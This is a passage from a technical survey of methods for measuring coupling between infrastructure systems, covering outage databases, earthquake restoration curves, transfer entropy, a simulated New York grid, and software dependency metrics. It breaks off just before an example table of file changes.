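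Estimates depend as much on how incidents are coded as on how many there are. From a news story, a researcher has to decide which failure came first and whether it caused the others. Stergiopoulos and colleagues reproduce the usual definitions. In a cascading failure, one infrastructure's failure disables part of another. In an escalating failure, it makes a separate failure worse or longer. In a common-cause failure, one event such as a flood hits both. The 2004 flood at the Rome telecommunications site shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. It disrupted the airport, the power distributor, a press agency, post offices, banks, and fixed and mobile phone service. Coded as a cascade, it has one initial failure and six children, all in the second generation, so the failure reached many services but spread only one step. Coded by a researcher who had seen only a story about the airport,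 it has one child. If the flood had also filled a bank's basement, a hurried coder could easily have attributed the bank's outage to the phone failure instead of the flood.

### What reaches the news

Newspapers prefer to report failures that spread. Suppose that 5 percent of serious failures spread to another sector, and that the press reports half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Then 21 percent of the incidents in the database will be cascades, four times the true share. If local news websites later double the coverage of ordinary failures, the share drops to 12 percent with no change in the infrastructure. A trend in a news database is therefore weak evidence of a trend in coupling. This database nearly doubled in size between the two papers, which mostly reflects how fast the researchers were adding incidents.

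The bias runs the other way for long chains, because their distant effects seldom make the news. If each link independently has a 50% chance of being reported, only about one in 16 four-link chains will appear complete. Feedback is even less likely to be reported, because the second half of an interdependency is often a delay, such as a slow repair by a crew that can't reach its control room by phone. Interdependencies may be scarce in the reports as much because journalists miss them as because they rarely occur.

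Mandatory reporting removes some of this bias. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 51 reports of severe telecom outages in 2011 that national authorities submitted under an EU directive. Storms, floods and heavy snow had a big effect on the providers' power supply and caused incidents that lasted 45 hours on average. This supports the news-based finding that telecoms depends on power. But because the reports cover only severe outages, they omit the many cases in which a generator started and customers noticed nothing. Without those cases, we can't work out what share of power cuts spread to the telephone network, and so can't estimate λ₁₂.

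Regulators could collect the missing data without asking companies to share network diagrams. Each operator would report the start time of every serious failure, which supplier it had lost, if any, and whether its backup had worked. With start times, analysts could group failures across sectors as Dobson groups line outages, or look for lagged correlation between the sectors' records. The one-hour gap would need to be longer, because a town with a full water tank can still have water nine hours after its pumps stop.

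## Estimating the direction and strength of coupling from time series

Outage records grow only when something fails, so even a large change in the propagation rate can take months to show. Utilities also record data such as tank levels, power flows and the number of customers with service every hour, whether or not anything fails. These time series can show which of two systems tends to change first and how closely the other follows. Researchers have compared such series both during recovery from earthquakes and in ordinary operation.

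### Recovery after the 2010 Chile earthquake

A restoration curve plots the share of service restored against the time since a disaster. If telephones need electricity, the phone curve should repeat the rises and pauses of the power curve after some delay. *Quantification of Lifeline System Interdependencies* (Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski, 2012) used this idea to estimate coupling strengths after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile on 27 February 2010. *Spatial-Temporal Quantification of Interdependencies Across Infrastructure Networks* (Chan and Dueñas-Osorio, 2014) sets out the calculation.

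The curves need preparation because every restoration curve rises towards 100 percent, and any two rising curves correlate even if the systems have nothing to do with each other. The method therefore works on second differences, the day-to-day change in the day-to-day change. In this invented example the phones repeat the power curve two days later:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
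| Power restored (%) | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phones restored (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Power, second difference | – | – | 30 | 10 | −30 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Phones, second difference | – | – | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | −30 | 0 | −10 |

The next step is to shift one series against the other and calculate the correlation at each shift, or lag. For systems j and k at lag h, the cross-correlation is

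$$\rho_{jk}(h) = \frac{\sum_t (x_{j,t+h} - \bar{x}_j)(x_{k,t} - \bar{x}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{j,t} - \bar{x}_j)^2 \, \sum_t (x_{k,t} - \bar{x}_k)^2}}$$

where x is the differenced series and x̄ its average. With phones as j and power as k, the example gives −0.3 at lag 0, zero at lag 1, 1.0 at lag 2 and zero at lag 3. The peak is at lag 2, so the phones follow the power by two days. A peak at a negative lag would mean that the phones led. The raw curves, by contrast, already correlate at 0.80 with no lag at all, which mostly reflects the fact that both go up.

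In this example, 90 percent of the peak comes from two days, the day the power recovery sped up sharply and the day it slowed. Estimates from a single earthquake often depend on a few such days, so a reporting error on one of them could change the estimated lag.

Finally, the method combines the peak and its lag into one index:

$$S_{jk} = \begin{cases} \rho_{jk}(h) & h = 0 \\ -\rho_{jk}(h) \,/\, (1 + \sqrt{|h|}) & h \neq 0 \end{cases}$$

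A long delay therefore counts as weak coupling. The formula printed by Chan and Dueñas-Osorio gives a negative index for a positive correlation at any lag other than zero, whichever system led, so the direction has to come from the lag. The next table gives the absolute value of the index, calculated from the correlations and lags listed in *Lifeline System Interdependencies* (Dueñas-Osorio, 2012) for the Bío-Bío region, which includes the neighbouring cities of Concepción and Talcahuano.

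| Recovered first | Recovered later | Peak correlation | Lag (days) | Size of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phones | Mobile phones | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Power | Fixed phones | 0.84 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Power | Mobile phones | 0.73 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Power | Water, Talcahuano | 0.79 | 13 | 0.17 |
| Power | Water, Concepción | 0.56 | 13 | 0.12 |
| Fixed phones | Water, Talcahuano | 0.96 | 11 | 0.22 |

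Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski interpret a peak with no significant lag as operational coupling, where one system needs the other to run. They interpret a peak with a significant lag as logistical coupling, where the recovery of one system helps crews organise the recovery of another. Under this interpretation, phones needed power to run, while water depended on power logistically, since crews still had to dig up, weld and replace pipes for days afterwards.

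The index combines the strength of a link with its speed, but the hypothetical utility's manager would want to see them separately. An index of 0.35 could describe a strong correlation with a two-day delay or a weak one with no delay. For the same correlation, the index also halves when the lag goes from 0 to 1, so with daily records the result can depend on what time of day each company counted its customers. Reporting the correlation and the lag separately avoids both problems.

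Some of the Chilean figures also look suspicious. The highest correlation between two different services, 0.96, is between fixed phones and Talcahuano's water 11 days later. Water crews do need phones, but it is hard to see why they would need them more than the water system needs electricity. In the same source, the region's fixed phones lead Talcahuano's power by three days, with a correlation of 0.74. Taken at face value, this would mean that the city's power depends on the region's phones. A more likely explanation is that the phone curve covers the whole region, while the power curve covers one city that recovered late.

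### Direction, distance and a second earthquake

Keeping only the peak lag also discards information when one system helps another at several delays, such as by powering its pumps immediately and its repair depots a week later. *Quantifying Directional Dependencies from Infrastructure Restoration Data* (2016) therefore proposes an index that puts more emphasis on direction and gives equal weight to dependencies found at different lags. Its case study is the February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Equal weighting keeps slow logistical links from looking weak merely because they are slow, but it makes the index less useful for estimating how soon a disruption in one system will affect another.

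Krishnamurthy, Kwasinski and Dueñas-Osorio (2016), in *Comparison of Power and Telecommunications Dependencies and Interdependencies*, repeated the analysis for power and phones after the 2011 magnitude 9.0 earthquake in Japan. Power recovery was strongly coupled to phone recovery in both countries, and it led mobile recovery more strongly than landline recovery. Finding the same pattern in two very different countries is better evidence than a result from either earthquake alone.

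The ranking of mobile and fixed phones is less certain because it depends on which power curve the analyst uses. In Dueñas-Osorio's figures for Bío-Bío, fixed phones have the higher peak correlation with the region's power (0.84, against 0.73 for mobile phones), but mobile phones have the higher peak correlation with Talcahuano's power (0.83, against 0.74 for fixed phones).

Landlines and mobile phones recovered together in both countries. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think this is probably because the two share switching centres and transmission links. This makes the highest index in the Chilean table, 0.74, a case of common-mode coupling. A second switching centre might therefore help, but giving mobile phones a backup against the loss of landlines would not.

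Coupling can also differ from one district to the next. In *Spatial Quantification of Lifeline System Interdependencies*, Wu, Dueñas-Osorio and Villagrán (2012) recorded how many days power and water took to return at 94 locations in an area of about 20 by 10 kilometres around Concepción and Talcahuano. Power took 1 to 61 days and water 3 to 75. They mapped both across the area by kriging, which estimates the value at any point as a weighted average of nearby measurements. Then they compared the two maps, first in place and then with one shifted by various distances and directions.

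With no spatial shift, the correlation was 0.483. It fell towards zero as the shift grew to between 1 and 1.5 kilometres, which Wu and colleagues took as the distance over which the two systems affect each other. But the average distance from a location to its nearest neighbour was about 1.2 kilometres, so this estimate may partly reflect the spacing of the data. The team also warns that too fine a mesh between locations can create false correlations.

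Paredes-Toro, Dueñas-Osorio and Cimellaro (2014), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity of Spatial Lifeline System Interdependencies*, extended the method to fixed telephones and the internet. Five of the six pairs had correlations between 0.47 and 0.55. The sixth, telephone and internet, had a correlation of 0.969, and the team again suggests that shared central offices explain it.

Chan and Dueñas-Osorio added time to the maps and found that the distance over which power and water were coupled shrank in some cases from 2 kilometres to less than half a kilometre. They did not have a separate curve for every location, so they assumed that each location followed the shape of its city's curve. The later maps are also less informative because most locations had full service by then. With little variation left to correlate, the estimate falls whether or not the systems still depend on each other.

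### Shared damage and shared crews

Suppose that half the variation in both power and water repair times across a city comes from how badly the ground shook. Suppose also that the rest of the variation is unrelated and that neither system needs the other. The correlation between power and water repair times would still be 0.5. The Chilean studies found correlations of about this size, so those figures alone can't show that water depended on power.

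The two studies contain evidence of shared causes. Water repairs began in the south, near the treatment plant's intake, and moved north. Apart from this pattern, the water system's longest delays were in places where the earthquake had liquefied the soil. Wu and colleagues noticed that service in general returned to the south first, but could not tell whether this reflected the order of repairs or heavier damage in the north. They use "shared fate" for places within one network that resemble each other because of similar damage or repair priority, and the term applies equally to pairs of networks.

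Repair schedules can produce a lag that looks like dependence. If a city clears roads one district at a time, and the power company always starts work a week before the water company, water service will return a week after power in every district. The correlation would be high and water would clearly appear to depend on power, even if all the water pumps had generators and did not need the grid.

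Other evidence can separate these explanations. If water restoration depended on power, sites with working generators should have recovered earlier than sites without them in equally damaged streets. Repair logs can show whether a crew was waiting for electricity or for a pipe. Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski regard their method as valid only when it agrees with field information. *Quantifying Directional Dependencies from Infrastructure Restoration Data* likewise calls for qualitative studies alongside the numbers from Christchurch.

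*Data-driven estimation of interdependencies and restoration of infrastructure systems* (Monsalve and de la Llera, 2019) fits one statistical model to restoration data from six earthquakes instead of correlating curves in pairs. The model treats the recoveries of all the systems as processes that influence each other. Pooling earthquakes should make the estimates depend less on a few eventful days, but shared damage would still be mistaken for influence between systems unless the model also included a measure of damage.

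Even if an analyst handles these problems well, earthquakes are too rare to show how coupling changes from year to year. Ordinary operation produces data continuously, but the changes in that data are smaller and more regular, so analyzing them requires different methods.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Suppose the water utility wants to know whether the electricity price drives its pumps. It could check whether knowing past prices improves a forecast of the pumps' next move. This is the idea of Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. It compares two forecasts of a series y, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another series x:

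$$\begin{aligned} y_t &= a_0 + \sum_i a_i\,y_{t-i} + e_t \\ y_t &= b_0 + \sum_i b_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_i c_i\,x_{t-i} + u_t \end{aligned}$$

Here e and u are the forecast errors. The strength of the effect is

$$G_{x \to y} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(u)}$$

If adding prices reduces the error variance from 4 to 3, G is ln(4/3) = 0.29; if adding them does not reduce it, G is zero. Swapping x and y gives G for the other direction. The test measures only whether x helps to forecast y, so "causality" is too strong a word. The equations are also linear, so they could miss a scheduler that reacts the same way to unusually high and unusually low prices.

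Transfer entropy asks the same question without assuming a straight-line relationship. It builds on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. Standish (2014), in *Information Based Complexity of Networks*, relates information to the reduction in the receiver's uncertainty about the source. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of X reduces the uncertainty about Y's next value, once Y's own past is known:

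$$TE_{X \to Y} = \sum p(y^+, y^-, x^-)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y^+ \mid y^-, x^-)}{p(y^+ \mid y^-)} = H(Y^+ \mid Y^-) - H(Y^+ \mid Y^-, X^-)$$

The superscript + marks the next value, − marks the past, and H is entropy. When the data are normally distributed and the relationship is linear, transfer entropy is half of G, converted to bits. This gives 0.21 bits in the forecasting example.

For a worked case, let X be 1 in hours when power is expensive and 0 when it is cheap, and suppose that the price is as random as a coin toss. An hour later the pumps copy it, switching off (1) or on (0), but they get it wrong 10 percent of the time. The pumps' own past says nothing about their next state, so H(Y⁺|Y⁻) is 1 bit. Knowing the last price leaves only the uncertainty about whether the pumps will make an error:

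$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The transfer entropy from price to pumps is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. From pumps to price it is zero, because the pumps' past does not help predict a random price. The method has recovered the direction of the coupling and an estimate of its strength.

Now suppose that the price alternates between high and low every hour and the pumps follow it without error. The pumps then alternate too, so their last state is enough to predict the next one with certainty. H(Y⁺|Y⁻) is therefore zero, and knowing the price can't reduce it further. The transfer entropy is 0 bits, even though the price completely controls the pumps.

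Real controllers are neither random nor perfect, so the cases between these extremes matter more for monitoring. The table shows how the results change with how often the pumps copy the price correctly. Its values use one past hour of each series.

| Hours copied correctly | Correlation with the last price | Transfer entropy, random price (bits) | Transfer entropy, alternating price (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
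| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Transfer entropy rises steadily as the pumps copy a random price more accurately, but with an alternating price it rises only until the pumps are right about nine times in ten, then falls to zero. If the price alternated, a utility that improved its scheduler's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent would see transfer entropy drop from 0.21 to 0.06 bits, and might wrongly report that its pumps had become less dependent on the price. Electricity prices often follow a daily pattern, so they are more like the alternating series than the random one.

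Transfer entropy can never exceed H(Y⁺|Y⁻), so a utility that publishes both can see whether a low reading comes from a weak link or from a system that had become predictable. In the 99 percent case, H(Y⁺|Y⁻) is only 0.14 bits, so a transfer entropy of 0.06 bits is a large share of the maximum. The lagged correlation also keeps rising with the copying, but a shared daily rhythm can produce it too. The most direct check is to deliberately break the pattern, for example by giving the scheduler a slightly altered price in a few randomly chosen hours when the tank is full.

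### A simulated New York grid

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy*, applied transfer entropy to a model of New York State's proposed grid for 2040, in which wind, solar and water power replace fossil fuels. Most of the planned onshore generation is upstate, and most of the demand is around New York City. Grid planners divide the state into zones A to K, roughly from west to east and then south, and call the lines joining two zones an interface. Earlier studies had identified the E–G interface, between upstate and downstate, as the main bottleneck.

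The team ran 300 scenarios of climate and how much equipment the state builds, each with 22 years of weather, for a total of 6,600 scenario-years. In each scenario-year, they looked for the parts of the grid that help predict power shortages at one location in zone G. That location had the most frequent and severe shortages, and in over 99 percent of the scenarios, at least 90 percent of the shortage hours further downstate coincided with shortages there.

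For an interface, the hourly series was the flow as a share of the line capacity available in that hour, which hot weather can reduce. For wind and solar plants, it was curtailment, the share of available output that the grid could not take. Generation alone would have been ambiguous, because low output could mean either no wind or no room on the lines. The team used only data from June, July and August, because a method that averages over time assumes that the relationship stays the same.

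They also had to decide how much of the past to include. Too short a history for Y exaggerates transfer entropy, because it attributes to X what Y's own past would have predicted. For instance, if the water utility gave its model only the last hour of pump data, the price would seem to help predict a pumping routine that repeats every 24 hours. Too short a history for X understates transfer entropy. The team chose lengths by testing which past values best predicted each series.

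A raw transfer entropy is hard to interpret, because finite data give a positive value even for unrelated series. The usual remedy is a surrogate-data test, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the transfer entropy from the real X to Y.
2. Make many artificial versions of X that keep its general behaviour but lose its timing relative to Y.
3. Calculate the transfer entropy from each artificial version to Y.
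4. Call the real value significant if it exceeds at least 95 percent of the artificial ones.

The simplest way to make a surrogate, an artificial version of X, is to cut X at a random point and swap the two pieces. Tang and colleagues used a more careful method that preserves the local average and variance, so the surrogates still rise and fall at about the same times as the original. Even so, a 5 percent threshold will flag about one in 20 unconnected components as connected. They examined three scenarios closely.

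| Scenario | Flagged interfaces include | Share of hours with E–G congested |
|---|---|---|
| Ample wind and solar | G–H | 65% |
| Little wind and solar | A–B, B–C, I–J | 98% |
| Extreme heat | A–B, C–E, G–H, H–I, I–K | 97% |

Some of these findings would be hard to guess from a map but make physical sense. The A–B and B–C interfaces are in the far west of the state, a long way from zone G. When the state builds too little offshore wind, the city needs more power from the west, and those lines become congested. In that scenario, B–C was congested in 70 percent of the shortage hours. In the extreme-heat scenario, A–B was congested in 36 percent of shortage hours but only 7 percent of other hours.

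A flagged interface is not necessarily too small. Several of the lines flagged in the extreme-heat scenario carried less power than usual during shortages because the sun had set and little power was available. Adding capacity to them would not have reduced those shortages.

In the first scenario, the flow across the G–H interface helped to predict shortages but probably did not cause them. Zone F has the state's largest share of large-scale solar plants, and when its output falls, shortages in zone G rise and the flow from G to H changes.

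The test almost always missed E–G, the known bottleneck. It flagged the interface in less than 2 percent of the 6,600 scenario-years, below the 5 percent rate at which it should flag a component with no connection. In some years the interface was congested nearly all the time, so its series was almost constant and could not help to predict anything. In others, shortages coincided so closely with its congestion that the flow added no information to the history of shortages, as with the pumps that copy an alternating price perfectly.

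As demand grows from year to year, a line's transfer entropy may rise while congestion is occasional and then fall once congestion becomes routine. A planner who saw only the fall could dismiss the line as a concern just as it became the main constraint.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether planners could predict the pattern of flagged interfaces from broad features of a scenario. They sorted the scenario-years into three groups with similar patterns. A and B's outgoing interfaces recurred in two of the groups. They then trained a simple decision tree to predict the group from average temperature, solar, wind and water availability, and battery capacity. The tree scored 51.4 percent, which the team call a small improvement on guessing, although guessing among three groups would score only 33 percent on their measure. A planner with those five averages would still often be wrong about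 which lines matter, which supports the team's case for monitoring the grid directly.

The study uses a simulated grid, so readers can check its results against the grid's known workings, a major advantage over field data. But the simulation dispatches power optimally every hour. On a real grid, operator mistakes and meter failures would add noise, and the study doesn't test the method under those conditions.

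### Common drivers

A surrogate test can rule out chance, but not a third series that drives both X and Y. Suppose Z is a random binary series that marks, say, whether each hour is hot or mild. The power demand X copies Z one hour later, as people turn on their air conditioning, and the water demand Y copies it two hours later. Y's next value then always equals X's latest one, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, the highest possible for a binary series. This would pass any surrogate test, even though changing the power demand would not affect the water demand.

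The remedy is to give the forecast the history of Z as well:

$$TE_{X \to Y \mid Z} = H(Y^+ \mid Y^-, Z^-) - H(Y^+ \mid Y^-, Z^-, X^-)$$

With two hours of Z's history, this falls to zero in the example. In practice, an analyst has to know what Z is and have measured it. For infrastructure, the obvious candidates are temperature, time of day, day of the week, storms and, where several companies buy the same forecasting service, the forecast.

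The surrogates can account for time of day instead. The water utility could pair each day's pump record with another day's prices, which keeps the daily rhythm of both series and breaks only the hour-by-hour link. If the real pairing predicts no better than the mismatched ones, the shared rhythm explains the result. The same test would show that passive data can't settle the case of the perfectly regular scheduler, because every day's prices look alike.

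Conditioning on more series can also reveal links that pairwise tests miss. In the three New York scenarios, the test never flagged a battery, although batteries help prevent shortages. A battery upstream of a congested line can't send its power through, and an empty one downstream can't recharge, so a battery's effect depends on the state of the line. Testing the battery and line together might detect this effect. But the number of possible combinations grows too quickly for an exhaustive search to be practical, and each added series requires more data.

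### Following coupling over time

All these methods return one number for a stretch of data. To see how coupling changes, an analyst calculates the number for a window, moves the window forward and calculates it again. The window length determines which changes the results can show.

Short windows make transfer entropy estimates biased upward as well as noisy. Suppose the utility sorts both price and pump power into four levels and uses one past hour of each. Two unrelated series would then give an average transfer entropy of about 0.15 bits for a week of hourly data, 0.04 for a month and 0.003 for a year. A utility that changed from monthly to weekly windows would see its readings jump even if nothing had happened to the pumps. The window length has to stay fixed, or each reading needs its own surrogates.

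The window also limits how small a change the utility can detect. For the earlier example of pumps that copy a random price with 10 percent errors, the table shows how many hours are needed before and after a change to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It assumes that the hours are independent and uses the same 5 percent false-alarm rate as for outage counts.

| Errors change from 10% to | Transfer entropy changes from 0.53 to | Hours needed on each side | Days |
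|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 190 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 415 | 17 |
| 12% | 0.47 | 3,830 | 160 |

A 17-day window can therefore detect a halving of the error rate, but for the first 16 days after the change it mixes old and new data and shows only part of the difference. A one-day window would respond sooner, but its standard error would be about 0.19 bits, larger than the change itself. Real hours are also less independent than assumed here, so the true waiting times are longer.

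The lag provides an extra check that takes little work. Time-delay stability analysis, which *Comparison of Cross-Correlation and Joint-Recurrence Quantification Analysis Based Methods* (2020) discusses, identifies temporal relationships that stay stable. If the pumps respond to the price after one hour in nearly every window, a real link is more likely than if the best lag jumps between one hour and nine. If a previously stable lag shortens, say from an hour to five minutes after the utility automates its approvals, that is a direct sign that the coupling has become faster.

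Some changes happen at a particular time of day, and a month-long window averages them away. An analyst can instead pool repeated episodes, which statisticians call an ensemble. Tang and colleagues mention, but do not use, methods that estimate transfer entropy at each moment from many copies of the same process. The water utility could estimate the coupling between price and pumps at seven o'clock from 60 weekday evenings. In the 10 percent example, the standard error would be 0.12 bits. Adding the hours on either side would give 180 readings and reduce it to 0.07.

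That would show whether the price matters more at seven in the evening than at three in the morning, when the tank has longer to recover from a mistake. This detail depends on the assumption that the 60 evenings are alike. If the supplier updates the scheduler's model halfway through, the estimate describes neither version. Evenings also differ by season, so it is safer to compare this summer's evenings with last summer's than with the spring's.

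An analyst with a run of readings still has to decide when a change is real. Change-point tests do this by adding up evidence over successive readings instead of judging each one alone. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - 0.5\right)$$

Here x is the latest reading, μ is the usual level and σ is the standard error. The sum stays near zero while readings vary around μ and climbs when they stay above it. A second sum climbs when readings stay below μ, which is essential because a fall may mean tighter coupling.

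Suppose the utility calculates transfer entropy every week, with a usual level of 0.53 and a standard error of 0.073, and raises an alarm when the sum passes 5. The weekly readings are 0.55, 0.50, 0.58, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.69, with the change at the fourth. The sum runs 0, 0, 0.2, 2.0, 4.3 and 5.9, so the alarm comes at the sixth reading, two weeks after the first changed one. With this threshold, the two sums together would raise a false alarm about once in nine years. A smaller change, from 10 to 12 percent errors, would take about 15 weeks on average to detect. Lowering the threshold to 4 would shorten both delays, but false alarms would come about every three years.

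The test above needs a high threshold because it has to allow for a change in any week. If the utility knows when something changed, for example from a log that dates a software update, the analyst can compare the readings before and after that date directly and detect a smaller change with the same amount of data.

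## Measuring coupling in infrastructure software

A dated log of software updates helps explain changes in a time series, but engineers can also examine the software itself, sometimes before an update goes into service. They can read the code, record the messages that programs exchange, or look at which files developers tend to change together. Each approach produces numbers that a utility could track across releases, but there is much less evidence that these numbers predict faults.

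### What a map of pipes and wires leaves out

A drawing of the hypothetical water utility shows the pumps, tank, substation and telecom link, but not the software dependencies. The demand forecaster takes its meter readings from the billing system, and billing, maintenance and the control-room screens all check passwords with one login service. A fault in billing could therefore worsen the pump schedule, and a fault in the login service could lock out operators and repair crews at the same time.

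Links between programs are easy to overlook because a developer can create one in an afternoon, whereas a new pipe needs a budget, a contract and a trench. A link may also run through another company's data centre, or join business software to control software that a different department maintains.

Software engineers usually draw dependency arrows from the user to the supplier, whereas arrows in infrastructure dependency graphs run from the supplier to the user. Anyone who merges the two kinds of graph has to reverse one set of arrows.

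### Counting direct dependencies

Static measures come from reading the code without running it. The simplest ones count a module's neighbours, where a module is a unit of a program such as a file or a class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it). Coupling between objects, which Chidamber and Kemerer defined in 1994, is the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it. It ignores direction, so engineers often count outgoing dependencies (C_e, the modules that a module relies on) and incoming dependencies (C_a, the modules that rely on it) separately. The software engineer Robert Martin combined the two into an instability ratio:

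$$I = \frac{C_e}{C_a + C_e}$$

The ratio ranges from 0, for a module that supports others and relies on nothing, to 1, for a module that relies on others and supports nothing. "Instability" here means how readily changes elsewhere can force a module to change, not how likely it is to crash. Martin advised that modules depend only on modules more stable than themselves.

Suppose the utility's pump software has four modules. The scheduler depends on a cost calculator, which depends on a tank simulator, which depends on the demand forecaster. Their ratios are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so no module depends on one less stable than itself.

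### Propagation cost

These counts stop at immediate neighbours, but an error in the forecaster can reach the scheduler three steps away. Propagation cost includes such indirect dependencies. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, set out the calculation:

1. Build a matrix M with a 1 in row i and column j if module i depends directly on module j, and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Raise M to successive powers. M² counts the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths, and so on.
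3. Add the powers together, including M⁰, which makes each module reach itself.
4. Replace every positive number with 1. The result is the visibility matrix V.

For N modules, propagation cost is the share of V that contains a 1:

$$PC = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij}$$

Propagation cost is the average share of the program that a change to one module could affect. It differs from the propagation rate λ, which counts outages that actually followed others.

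In the chain, the scheduler reaches all four modules, the cost calculator three, the tank simulator two and the forecaster only itself. That makes 10 of 16 pairs, or 62.5 percent.

Now suppose the engineers notice that running the pumps raises pipe pressure, which increases leaks and therefore demand. They give the forecaster the scheduler's planned pump hours as an extra input. The last module in the chain now depends on the first, so every module depends directly or indirectly on every other, and propagation cost rises to 100 percent. The table compares this change with one in which the scheduler reads the forecast directly.

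| | Original chain | Scheduler also reads the forecaster | Forecaster also reads the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average coupling between objects | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average instability ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Propagation cost | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

Only propagation cost distinguishes the two additions, because only one of them closes a loop. Within the loop, a bad forecast alters the schedule, which alters the next forecast. The forecaster's individual instability ratio rises from 0 to 0.5, which hints at the difference, but the average hides this change.

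Large programs can have similar average coupling but differ widely in their indirect dependencies. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser with a large commercial system. Average coupling between objects was similar, at 5.39 and 4.86, but the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, made up 33 percent of Mozilla and 3.5 percent of the commercial system. Each of the 561 files in Mozilla's group depends directly or indirectly on 768 files, and another 448 files depend on the group and therefore on at least as many files. Mozilla has about 1,690 files in total, so these two sets alone put its propagation cost, the share of possible dependencies between files that exist directly or indirectly, at 27 percent or more.

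The measure suits comparisons over time. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, compared Mozilla with Linux and then followed Mozilla through a deliberate redesign. In a later study of 1,286 releases of 17 applications, they found that some programs change structure continuously and others in sudden jumps. A utility that checks its software once a year could therefore find a very different structure without knowing which release introduced it.

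Propagation cost also depends on modules outside the loop. If the supplier adds four unconnected reporting modules to the looped pump software, the figure falls from 100 percent to (16 + 4) / 64 = 31 percent, although the loop is unchanged. Reporting the number of modules in the largest loop alongside the percentage avoids this problem.

### Reaching a module and stopping it

A module that depends on another may or may not be able to work without it. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, studied both cases in several networks, including Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 software packages for biologists with 9,496 dependencies between them. They simulated the loss of a single dependency. When every package needed all its inputs, 442 packages failed, including 342 of the 1,416 that they treated as final outcomes.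 When packages could manage with some inputs missing, losses were smaller, and different measures were best at identifying the important links.

Propagation cost corresponds to the strict case. If the tank simulator can fall back on yesterday's forecast, the scheduler will survive an outage of the forecaster, but propagation cost will still be 62.5 percent. The same gap exists between substations that have a control link and substations that stop without one. Engineers can measure the software gap in the same way, by switching off each module in a test copy of the system.

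This kind of fallback protects against a missing forecast but not a wrong one. If the forecaster keeps sending plausible numbers that are 30 percent too low, nothing triggers the fallback. It makes sense to run the test twice, once with the module off and once with its output altered.

### Counting messages while the software runs

Reading code is a poor way to measure coupling between programs that call one another over a network, such as microservices, which are small programs that developers can update separately. Apolinário and de França (2021), in *A method for monitoring the coupling evolution of microservice-based architectures*, point out that developers can write these calls in many ways, some of them hidden in settings files. They therefore recorded traffic, using a small intermediary program beside each service to log every request and identify which services call which. In Spinnaker,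 an open-source tool for releasing software, they found dependencies that were missing from the project's own architecture diagram.

Traffic also gives a measure of strength. Dinh-Tuan and Six (2025), in *Optimizing Cloud-native Services with SAGA*, define the coupling between services u and v during a time window Δt as their share of all messages:

$$c_{u,v}(\Delta t) = \frac{m_{u,v}(\Delta t)}{M(\Delta t)}$$

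Here m is the number of messages between the two services and M is the number in the whole system. Dinh-Tuan and Six used this and other measures to decide which services should share a machine, and cut average delays by 23 percent in a test on a demonstration online shop. A share of traffic works well for placing services but less well for tracking risk.

Suppose the utility's scheduler and price feed exchange 60 of the 1,200 messages that its software sends in an hour. Measured as a share of all messages, their coupling is 5 percent. The utility then installs leak sensors, which send 1,800 messages an hour. The coupling drops to 60 / 3,000 = 2 percent, although nothing between the scheduler and price feed has changed. Tracking the message count, which stays at 60, avoids this false drop. Neither the count nor the share reflects the importance of the messages, since one command to stop the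 pumps matters more than a thousand sensor readings.

The connections found in traffic records also depend on the recording window. A normal week's traffic will not include an annual tariff update or a fallback that runs only when the price feed fails. Apolinário and de França had to write their own test scenarios to make Spinnaker's services use all their connections. Code analysis can find paths that nobody has used yet, and traffic records can show connections that are hard to recognise in code, so a utility that can do both should merge the lists. For a supplier's closed product, traffic records may be the only option.

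### Files that change together

Some dependencies appear neither in the code's structure nor in its traffic. If the tank's minimum level is written into both the scheduler and the alarm system, the two programs may never communicate, but a developer who changes one value has to change the other. Change coupling uses the project's history to find such pairs. The raw material is a list of commits, which are saved sets of changes, and analysts calculate three numbers for files X and Y:

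$$\begin{aligned} \text{support} &= P(X \text{ and } Y) \\ \text{confidence}(X \to Y) &= \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)} \\ \text{lift} &= \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)} \end{aligned}$$

Support is the share of commits that change both files. Confidence is the share of commits changing X that also change Y. Lift compares this with how often Y changes anyway, so a lift of 1 is what chance would produce. Here is an invented history of ten commits, in which a cross marks a change to the file:

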